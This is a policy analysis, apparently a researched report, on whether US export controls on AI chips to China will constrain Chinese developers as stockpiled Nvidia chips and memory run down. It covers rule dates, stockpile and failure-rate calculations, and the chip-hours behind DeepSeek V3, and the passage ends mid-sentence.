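# Whether US chip export controls on China will bite as stockpiled chips run down

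## What the United States restricted, and what China could buy first

United States export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed chips, chip parts, manufacturing tools or software to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It issued its first broad rule on AI chips in October 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS justified the rule by saying that China uses such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. BIS has tightened the rules several times since, but in January 2026 it loosened them for one class of chip.

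Chinese companies bought chips ahead of several of these restrictions, which makes the effect of the controls hard to judge. A Chinese laboratory may release a model in 2025 that it made with chips bought in 2022. Defenders of the controls therefore argue that the full effect has yet to show, because Chinese developers have been using stockpiled chips, and that the controls will bite as those stocks run down. Here, a control bites if it cuts compute (the computing work available for making and running AI models) enough to change what Chinese developers train, release or serve.

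### What an AI chip consists of

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors first built to draw images. AI models mainly multiply matrices and vectors, and a GPU can do many of these multiplications at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The American company Nvidia designs the GPUs most widely used for AI.

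A finished chip has a few separable parts. The logic die is a single piece of silicon that carries the processing cores. Patterning machines can expose only a limited area of silicon at a time, which caps the size of a die, so Nvidia has joined more than one die in a chip since its Blackwell generation of 2024. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the logic die, holds the numbers that make up the model and passes them to the cores. Its bandwidth, the rate at which it can pass them, often determines how fast the whole chip works, because the cores can't work without data. The package holds the dies and memory together and wires them to each other. Packaging is a separate step from making the silicon, often done at a different company, so companies can store dies and memory made in different years and assemble them into chips later. Finished chips also need fast links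 to each other, since thousands of them work on one large job.

Training is the process of creating a model, and inference is running it, whether for customers or for the developer's own purposes. These definitions follow *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Training now also involves inference, because developers have models generate text and chains of reasoning from which later models learn. AI policy analysts Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang wrote in January 2025 that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute for deployment.

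Training depends on calculating speed and the links between chips, while memory more often limits inference. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Heim for the US research institute RAND, puts the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 at 6.7 times that of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Yet Heim and Huang rated the H20 highly capable for running frontier models, meaning those at or near the best available. A restriction based only on calculating speed can therefore hamper training but leave much of inference unaffected.

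### The restrictions and their dates

| Restriction | What it cut off | First announced or reported | In force | What Chinese buyers could still get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Nvidia A100 and H100 | 26 August 2022 (notice to Nvidia); 7 October (rule) | 26 August for the A100 and H100; 21 October for chips generally | A800 and H800, for about a year |
| October 2023 rule | A800, H800 and comparable chips | 17 October 2023 | Due 17 November; 23 October for Nvidia's data-centre chips | A800 and H800 for six more days; later the slower H20 |
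| December 2024 rule | HBM sold as a separate part | July 2024 (press reports) | December 2024 | HBM for about five months; after that, HBM inside finished H20s |
| April 2025 licence requirement | H20 | 9 April 2025 (notice to Nvidia) | On notice | H20 until the notice |
| January 2026 rule | Nothing: a loosening for the H200 | 13 January 2026 | January 2026 | H200, with a licence |
| November 2026 rule | Large-scale remote access to restricted chips in data centres abroad | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026; 90 days for existing suppliers | Rented computing abroad, until the rule applied |

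The A100 was Nvidia's leading chip in 2022 and the H100 its successor. The United States restricted both before it issued the October rule. Nvidia disclosed in a filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, that the government had told it on 26 August 2022 that any future export of either chip to China, including Hong Kong, needed a licence, effective immediately. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported that Nvidia stood to lose up to $400 million in sales. The two weeks between the October rule's publication and its start therefore gave buyers no extra time to import these two chips without a licence.

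The rule's thresholds left a much larger opening. It restricted only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of the links between chips, so a chip that stayed under either one remained legal. Government sources told CSIS that officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design anything new for China. The officials did not know that Nvidia could alter chips after manufacture. Each chip contains tiny electrical fuses that Nvidia normally uses to switch off defective sections. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links without changing their processing power, and sold them as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, required minor re-engineering.

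Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, and RAND says the government realised this a month after the rule. BIS did not change the thresholds until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year to the end of that month. Some of those sales were of chips that few people use for AI, and nobody outside the company has precise figures for the A800 and H800.

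On 17 October 2023 BIS announced new controls to close the loophole. A filing by Nvidia (2023) on the same day listed the A800 and H800 among the chips covered, along with a gaming card, the RTX 4090. The rule was to start on 17 November. Nvidia had completed its China orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some 2024 orders before then, according to Fortune (2023), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report on $5 billion of orders at stake. But Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) recounts that the government told Nvidia on 23 October that the controls applied at once to data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, which cut the notice for those chips from a month to six days. TPP is the speed score that US rules now use to decide whether a chip is restricted. Even the full month would have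 been a minor gap compared with the year in which a near-equivalent chip stayed legal.

Press reports in July 2024 revealed that the US government planned to ban HBM exports to China, but it did not impose the ban until December. RAND judged that the delay let China stockpile enough HBM to keep domestic chip production going "for a while", but gave no figure. Chinese buyers could also keep getting HBM inside the H20, which stayed on sale.

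China had no comparable period in which to buy logic dies legally. According to RAND, reports in October 2024 revealed that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, had produced large numbers of restricted dies for Huawei, in breach of the controls. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule on the checks that chip factories must make on their customers. Huawei's stock of these dies thus came from a failure of enforcement, unlike the stocks of A800s and H800s, which were bought legally.

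The United States restricted the H20 without a formal notice period. Nvidia (2025) reported that it learned of the licence requirement on 9 April 2025, after selling $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter, and that it could not ship another $2.5 billion. But buyers had some warning, because Heim and Huang, RAND and others had publicly called for restricting the H20 in January and February. The sales figure alone does not show how much was early buying and how much was ordinary demand.

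The January 2026 rule loosened the controls. BIS began reviewing licence applications for the H200, a faster relative of the H100, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). But in August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China in its outlook for the following quarter.

Remote access means using chips in another company's data centre, usually by renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that officials were drafting a change. BIS announced the new rule on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing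 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and data centres already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Customers cannot stockpile rented computing time. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), whereas a ban on shipments does not affect chips already delivered.

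### The claim that the controls act with a delay

The argument over the controls took its current form after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek had reported in December that training the underlying model, V3, took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Within about two weeks, several defenders of the controls replied that it was too early to judge.

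Heim and Huang wrote that controls on hardware "operate with a time lag and haven't yet had time to bite." They argued that real restrictions on AI chips started only in October 2023, because until then Chinese companies could buy H800s, which performed much like H100s for DeepSeek's purposes. Chinese companies were still running data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building for hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the controls to be tested when the Chinese data centres needed upgrading or expansion. If the next generation of models took 100,000 chips to train, the controls would significantly affect Chinese frontier development. Even if training took fewer chips, Chinese companies would have less compute for serving users and generating training data.

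*DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, also dated the controls' full effect to October 2023 and said that they "have not yet had an opportunity to fully bite." It described a different mechanism, based on the fixed performance threshold. New chip generations take two to three years to develop and reach users, so a ceiling set at roughly the level of the H100 excludes little when BIS writes it and more with each new generation, while the GPUs that Chinese firms have stockpiled grow old.

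RAND wrote that "export controls need time to take effect". Lin and Heim pointed out that DeepSeek had acquired a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the restrictions and trained V3 on H800s. CSIS took much the same view of the past, attributing DeepSeek's success in large part to the delayed effect of the flawed first rule. These publications are not fully independent of each other, since Heim is an author of two of them.

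DeepSeek's reported training chips were legal when sold, so V3 is weak evidence of what a working ban would do. The evidence that DeepSeek used those chips is fairly good. CSIS notes that many of its engineering methods make most sense on chips with slow links, which is how the H800 differs from the H100, although this cannot show that the company used nothing else. The forecast that a shortage will follow depends on how well the controls work and on whether the ceiling on what China can buy stays fixed. Heim and Huang said that their account assumed controls that work perfectly, and that the real ones do not, citing credible reports of large-scale smuggling. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the H200 policy shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

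The larger weakness is that none of these writers said how long the delay would last. The Foundation for American Innovation came closest, giving two to three years per chip generation and treating 2025 to 2027 as the decisive period. Unless the delay has a stated length, people can use it to explain away any Chinese success. Delay also gives China time to find substitutes. CSIS reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about domestic chip production had eased, and that a network of more than 2,000 companies was aiming for over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. If Chinese factories reach that goal before the stockpiles run out, the predicted shortage may never happen.

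### Three things called a stockpile

The question is hard to answer partly because people use "stockpile" to mean chips in storage, chips already installed in data centres, or parts waiting for assembly. A halt in supply affects each differently.

A company that has stockpiled 10,000 chips and installs 1,000 a month can keep expanding its data centres for ten months. After that, it cannot add more chips unless it finds another supplier.

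Stockpiled parts run out too. Most leading AI chips need both logic dies and HBM, so the scarcer part limits how many chips can be made. A manufacturer with a million dies and enough memory for half of them can make half a million chips, and getting more dies would not raise that number.

Training a model does not use up the chips it runs on. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and, apart from any that failed, could use them again for its next model. But installed chips fall behind newer hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip that was the fastest when new has a little under a quarter of the newest chip's speed after three years, and about a seventh after four. Memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so the same three-year-old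 chip still has more than half the newest one's bandwidth. Old chips should therefore stay useful longer for inference limited by memory bandwidth than for training. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that old chips use more energy for the same work and have slower networking, though owners can compensate for a time with better engineering or by paying the higher cost.

So the prediction that the controls will bite as stocks run down covers two different events. The first is running out of stored chips or parts, which stops deliveries to a data centre or a chipmaker's assembly line on a date that an outsider could in principle estimate. RAND's remark about memory lasting "for a while" is a prediction of this sort. The second is losing the ability to add to installed chips. The country's compute then stays roughly level while its rivals' compute grows, and the change has no clear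 date. Heim and Huang's data centres awaiting an upgrade fall into this second group. The Foundation for American Innovation's stockpiled GPUs that "begin to age and need replacing" mostly do too, since an owner usually replaces a working chip to get a better one, which the controls keep China from buying.

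## How to calculate how long a stockpile lasts

### Stored chips and parts

The number of months a stockpile of chips or parts lasts is its size divided by monthly use. A company that has stored 10,000 chips and installs 1,000 a month runs out in ten months. If smugglers or domestic factories supply it with another 400 chips a month, the stockpile lasts almost 17 months. If it instead gets no new chips and installs 10 percent more each month than the month before, it runs out in a little over seven months.

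Outsiders rarely know these figures, so they usually have to infer what is left by estimating how much was added to the stockpile and how much was used. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, did this for memory in a report on the chip plans of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch started from the roughly 13 million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks that Chinese firms accumulated before the December 2024 rule, and assumed that 80 percent of them, or 166 million gigabytes, went to Huawei. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, assuming that a fifth of the packages failed. The rest would be enough for another 280,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips from the start of 2026.

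The result changes a lot with small changes in its inputs because it is the difference between two large numbers. If Huawei received 70 percent of the memory instead of 80, there would be enough left for only 150,000 chips. At 90 percent, there would be enough for 410,000.

Companies also adapt when a part gets scarce. Epoch AI thinks Huawei fitted one of its main 2026 chips with slower, more plentiful memory for this reason. A shortage can therefore change what a company makes before the part runs out, so a forecast should give a range of months.

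### Chips that break

A stock of installed chips shrinks as chips break. If a fraction f of them fails each year and the owner can't replace them, (1 − f)^t of the stock remains after t years. After five years, 95 percent of the chips remain if the annual failure rate is 1 percent, 77 percent if it is 5 percent, and 17 percent if it is 30 percent. Published failure rates cover most of the range from 1 to 30 percent, largely because they measure different things.

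Much of the recent data counts interruptions to training rather than permanent chip losses. The GPUs on a large training job usually work in lockstep, so one fault can stop them all. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. If every failure destroyed a GPU, Meta would lose 29 percent of the cluster in a year.

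Most failures do not permanently disable a GPU. Salpekar and colleagues classified 678 interruptions of a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with causes that included software bugs, maintenance, network cables and storage drives. Faults in the GPUs' memory, cores and cooling contacts caused 214, or just under a third. The job suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs in each server, the usual number for H100s, that is about three GPU faults a year for every 100 GPUs. Including faults in PCIe devices, the parts that plug into a server's main data connection, raises the figure to about five, although only some of those faults involved GPUs. The rate of permanent GPU failure is probably lower, since some faulty GPUs work again after a reset. But Meta also isolates misbehaving GPUs aggressively, which keeps some bad chips out of the count.

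*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from failures that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites data from 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs where it resolved 73 percent. Neither figure gives the rate at which hardware fails permanently, because the remaining failures include machines that only needed a reset.

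*DumpsterCluster* (2026) comes closer to a count of dead chips. It describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s. Eight of the 58 incidents that year required a replacement part, and only one of those parts was a GPU. That is a death rate of 0.8 percent a year for chips that were already old. With only one death, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 4 percent.

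The high figures come from older or broader counts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes an annual loss rate of 0.3, based on the Titan supercomputer's 18,688 GPUs, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Replacements installed from 2017 lasted significantly longer, so the original cards may have had a defect. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. American owners get most repaired machines back, but a Chinese owner of restricted chips may be unable to send them to the vendor or obtain the parts, so failures that lasted a few weeks at IBM could be permanent.

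No large operator appears to have published a recent count of permanently failed chips across its whole fleet. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. This suggests the chips last a long time, but Amazon may have replaced failed GPUs without retiring the servers. A permanent failure rate of about 5 percent a year seems a cautious assumption for stockpiled data-centre chips, with 1 and 30 percent as the low and high cases.

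Failures also make part of a stock unavailable at any given moment. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analyzes two and a half years of errors on Delta, a system with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. It projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to handle failures. By that estimate, 100,000 chips can reliably support a job that needs 83,000 to 95,000.

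A chip can become unprofitable before it breaks. Fortune (2026) reported figures in which an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity. This applies less to a Chinese company that cannot buy the newer chips. For such a company, an old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs in power and upkeep.

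### Chips that fall behind

Even if no chips fail, frontier training runs take longer on the same stockpile as they grow. A run's duration is the number of operations it requires divided by the product of the number of chips, the rated speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would finish a run of that size in 146 days. A million would take about 15 days.

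If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, a stockpile ten times larger lasts only log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4, years longer. A million chips would need 15 days for this year's run, 73 days for next year's and a full year for the one after that. After 1.4 years, a run would take them 146 days, as long as this year's run takes the smaller stock.

Turning this into a date requires a limit on how long a training run can last. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and methods. A developer cut off from better chips gains less by waiting. Removing hardware progress from Epoch AI's calculation raises the limit to about 11 months, which delays the date by less than two months if the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year.

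The table counts from a run of Grok 4's size and assumes that the owner adds no chips and loses none.

| H100s in the stock | Share free for one run | Time for a run of Grok 4's size | Years until a frontier run takes nine months, at fivefold growth | The same, at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | All | 146 days | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | A fifth | 2 years | Already past | Already past |
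| 1,000,000 | All | 15 days | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | A fifth | 73 days | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The rows with a fifth of the stock are more realistic, though even a fifth may be too high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 percent of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, also Chinese. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These spending figures exclude compute for serving customers. However, the shares are averages over a year, and a company that postpones its experiments can put half its chips on one run for a few months. Using a fifth of the chips instead of all of them shortens the time a stockpile lasts by exactly one year at fivefold annual growth, and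 by 1.8 years at 2.5-fold growth.

Utilisation of 40 percent is also optimistic for the chips China bought. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for H800s in the main phase of training, because of their weaker memory and links. At those rates, 100,000 H800s would take 167 to 390 days to complete the run. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut the time by up to half, because it doubles an H100's rated speed.

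Newer estimates have not changed the starting figures. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and estimated that training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. Larger runs may exist, since many developers no longer publish the details needed to estimate their training compute. If the trend held after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would occupy 100,000 H100s for two years.

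Growth could well slow down. Part of the fivefold rise came from longer runs, whose duration Epoch AI found to be growing 1.4-fold a year. On that trend they reach the nine-month limit around 2027, though the estimate allows for any year from 2025 to 2029. Without the lengthening, fivefold growth becomes about 3.6-fold, and a tenfold larger stock buys 1.8 years. Growth in hardware gives a range of lower rates:

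- The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 3.3-fold a year, at which a tenfold larger stock buys 1.9 years.
- The speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, as Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found. At that rate a tenfold larger stock buys 2.5 years.
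- New computing capacity sold worldwide has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth of leading supercomputers equally to a 1.6-fold yearly rise in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold yearly rise in the speed of each chip. A developer that can buy more chips but not better ones would have to multiply its chip count by 2.5 every year to keep pace.

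Chip failures change these estimates only slightly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) combines the two kinds of loss by adding the rate of permanent failure to the rate of obsolescence. Its formula concerns computers in space but applies equally well on the ground. If frontier runs grow fivefold and 5 percent of chips fail each year, a tenfold larger stock still adds 1.4 years, and even at Titan's failure rate it adds 1.2. For frontier training, uncertainty about how fast chips fail therefore matters much less than uncertainty about how fast frontier runs grow.

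### Adding up different chips

Stockpiles usually contain several kinds of chips, so analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its rated speed by an H100's. Epoch AI compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, or in 16-bit arithmetic for chips such as the Ascend 910C that do not support 8-bit.

The H100-equivalent suits the training calculation fairly well, but it leaves out differences that matter for Chinese stocks. An H800 counts as a full H100 because the two have the same rated speed, although the H800's connections to other chips are slower. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, based on RAND's ratio of 6.7 H20s to one H100, although it runs trained models well. The unit also doesn't account for software. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to achieve less in practice than the conversion implies.

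One remedy is to measure memory bandwidth instead of processing speed. Epoch AI used both measures to compare Nvidia's 2026 output with what Huawei could make that year using only Chinese HBM. Nvidia's lead was nearly 200-fold in processing speed and 71-fold in bandwidth. Such measures can diverge quickly. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are therefore a reasonable guide to whether a stockpile can train a frontier model, but a poor guide to how many users it can serve.

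A national total also overstates what any one developer can use. Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The table's figures for a million H100-equivalents assume that one company controls them all. If a dozen Chinese companies split the same number, they could not match those figures unless they pooled their chips.

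### What would show that the controls bite

These calculations estimate when a stockpile should stop being enough. Whether the controls then constrain Chinese developers depends on what those developers do. Several observations would help determine whether the controls are working, though each could have other causes.

| What to observe | Would suggest a bite | Would count against it | Other causes to rule out |
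|---|---|---|---|
| Prices for renting AI chips | They rise faster in China than abroad | They fall, or only follow prices abroad | Worldwide demand |
| Waiting times | Companies with money wait months for chips, or ration their users | Data centres have chips standing idle | Shortage of power; government orders on which chips to buy |
| New models | Developers delay models or make them smaller for lack of chips | Their largest runs keep growing as fast as American ones | Failed runs; a preference for cheaper models |
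| Distance to the frontier | It widens after the stock should have run out | It stays the same or narrows for years | Better algorithms; learning from the outputs of American models |

Prices are the quickest signal but also the easiest to misread. In May 2026, demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Under those conditions, a rise in Chinese prices is weak evidence about the effect of export controls unless it exceeds the rise elsewhere.

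Waiting times help to distinguish a lack of chips from a lack of money. Denain and Wu put a year of research compute at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, compared with $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. A company that trains small models because it cannot pay for large ones would do so even without export controls, except to the extent that the controls raise the price of chips. A company that has the money but cannot find a seller is much better evidence that the controls are limiting it.

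Delayed and smaller models come closest to the definition of a bite, but they appear late. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to models released a quarter later, which suggests waiting at least three months after a stockpile runs out before drawing conclusions from a release schedule. Developers' explanations should be treated with some caution, since a chip shortage is easier to admit than a failed training run.

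The gap with the frontier matters most to the policy but is the hardest measure to tie to chips. Using it requires a baseline from before the shortage, such as Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model in cyber capabilities, made by Z.ai, trailed closed models by six to seven months. A steady gap would not prove that chips are plentiful, because Chinese developers could be short of compute and still keep up by copying. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by the American developer Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. But if the gap held for several years after the stocks ran out, the controls would have failed in their main purpose, whatever the reason.

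None of these observations can count against a claim that the controls "will bite later", because a delay of unstated length can explain any of them. A testable version must include a stock of chips, a date, and something that will fall or stop growing after that date. The claim that the controls have failed also needs a date, because a strong model made with chips acquired before a restriction is consistent with both claims.

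Epoch AI's memory forecast has the right form because events can prove it wrong. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled HBM to run out in 2026, after which Chinese output of AI chips should fall to the level that memory from domestic makers and smugglers can support. If Huawei is still using stockpiled memory well into 2027, the stock was larger or the use slower than Epoch AI assumed. If the memory runs out on time but chip output keeps rising on Chinese-made parts, Epoch AI will have estimated the stock correctly but been wrong that the controls would bite.

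The training calculation can also produce a dated forecast. According to the table, a developer with a million H100-equivalents, a fifth of them free, and no new supply falls behind frontier runs within about 0.8 to 1.4 years. If it is still training at frontier scale after three years, it found more chips, used more than a fifth of its fleet, or the frontier grew more slowly than 2.5-fold a year. Anyone who then revises the date should say which of these happened.

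## The A100 and H800 chips bought before October 2023

When defenders of the controls said in early 2025 that Chinese developers were still using chips they had bought earlier, they mainly meant three Nvidia models. Chinese companies could buy the A100 until August 2022, and the A800 and H800 until October 2023. These are the oldest stockpiled chips, so they should have run short first.

### Why the A800 and H800 stayed on sale

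The October 2022 rule restricted only chips that reached limits on both link speed and processing power, so the A800 and H800 could still be sold. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consulting firm, the limits were a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, and a TPP of 4,800. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 and H800 both have a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, so the H800 was legal only because its links were slower. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) gives a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second for Nvidia's own A100 servers. That is exactly the limit, so any reduction in link speed was enough to make the A800 legal.

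CSIS cites reporting by The Information that the A800 and H800 performed so much like the chips they replaced that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. The H800 was available for less time than the A800, nearly seven months according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

### How many chips Chinese companies bought

The best-documented A100s belong to High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, which had more than 10,000 by mid-2022. Only four other Chinese companies owned as many chips at the time, according to CSIS. If their chips were also A100s, the five companies together held at least 50,000.

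The most specific figures for the later chips come from press reports of orders. Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023), citing the Financial Times, reports that by August 2023 Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of GPUs for 2024. JW Insights adds that fear of new export controls drove the buying, and that the 2024 figure came from two people close to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) cites a separate Chinese press report that ByteDance alone had ordered about 100,000 A100s and H800s for around $1 billion. The chips differ between the two reports, so both may be right, but adding the figures could count some purchases twice.

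The $4 billion should mostly stay out of the total, because the US government stopped shipments in October 2023, before those chips were due.

Epoch AI instead starts from Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware. It divides that revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's earnings commentary, and then divides each model's share by its estimated price. This gives 26,235 A800s for the second quarter of 2023, with a range of 20,136 to 34,327. Four quarters at that rate would total about 105,000, close to the Financial Times figure for the year. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the revenue method also relies on press reports for its prices.

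SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2023 that China had acquired "hundreds of thousands" of A800s and H800s. Nvidia's $9 billion of sales to China in the year to October 2023 allow a rough check on the upper end. That much money would buy 750,000 A800s at Epoch AI's price of $12,000 each, or 360,000 H800s if each cost the $25,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an H100. Counting an A800 as about 0.32 of an H100 and an H800 as one, that is between 240,000 and 360,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the mix. The true figure should be lower, because not all of the revenue came from AI chips. But the estimate leaves out chips that Nvidia billed to addresses outside China, and the A100s bought earlier.

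### How long the companies said their chips would last

In November 2023, a month after the new rule, several Chinese companies told investors and reporters how long they could manage with the chips they already had.

Tencent was the most confident. Its president, Martin Lau, said it had enough Nvidia chips for "at least a couple more generations" of its Hunyuan model, according to BusinessLive's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023). He told analysts that Tencent had been the first to order H800s and owned one of the largest inventories in China, Bloomberg reported. He also warned that the restrictions would eventually affect Tencent's cloud business, which rents computing to other companies, and they did. On a later earnings call, Lau said Tencent still had enough GPUs for its own use but was putting its own needs ahead of its customers', and that cloud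 revenue would otherwise be growing faster (Sun, in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). The Institute for Progress infers from Tencent's own reports that it may have trained a later model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s, which were not part of its 2023 stock.

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the company's reserve would let it keep improving its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for one or two years (Fan, 2023, *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu*). That period would end between November 2024 and November 2025. Li expected to serve users partly with less powerful chips, since inference needs less computing power than training. Baidu had also reportedly ordered AI chips from Huawei (South China Morning Post, *Baidu forecasts AI revenue growth and limited short-term impact*). New versions of Ernie after 2025 would therefore not be evidence that the Nvidia chips had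 lasted.

Alibaba blamed the new restrictions when it abandoned a plan to spin off its cloud business (Fortune, 2023), and warned that they could limit its ability to upgrade its technology (Li, 2023). In April 2024 its chairman, Joe Tsai, forecast that Chinese companies could keep training large language models on their chip inventory for "the next year or 18 months" (Business Today, 2024). That period ended between April and October 2025. Before it ended, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered more than $16 billion of H20s.

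Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, told Bloomberg that the company had bought enough chips for 18 months, or until about May 2025. Shilov points out in *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban* that this reveals little, because Lee may have meant that the chips would cover the models on the company's roadmap, and outsiders did not know how large those models were or how many chips they needed. By January 2024, 01.AI was also exploring how to use Chinese chips, which would mean rewriting some of its programs, according to DIGITIMES.

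The same objection applies to the other companies. None of them gave both a number of chips and a rate of use, and Tencent and Baidu had reason to reassure the investors they were addressing. Chinese companies were drawing on their stockpiles by June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). But the forecasts were never properly tested, because they assumed that the supply of Nvidia chips had stopped, and Nvidia kept selling H20s in China until April 2025. By then, most of the forecast periods had ended or nearly ended.

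### DeepSeek's chips and the training of V3

DeepSeek has published enough about its hardware to show what one company did with such a stock.

High-Flyer built its cluster of 10,000 A100s in 2021, a year before the United States restricted the chip. An and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, write that the company chose a cheaper version of the A100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, because many popular models then had fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This version reached about 83 percent of the calculating speed of the one in Nvidia's own servers, and the whole system cost about half as much. When large language models arrived, the engineers added direct links between the cards. An and colleagues describe the cluster as a way to get cheap computing for the work of the time, so these chips are a stockpile only in the sense that High-Flyer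 bought them before the ban.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the chip-hours down as follows:

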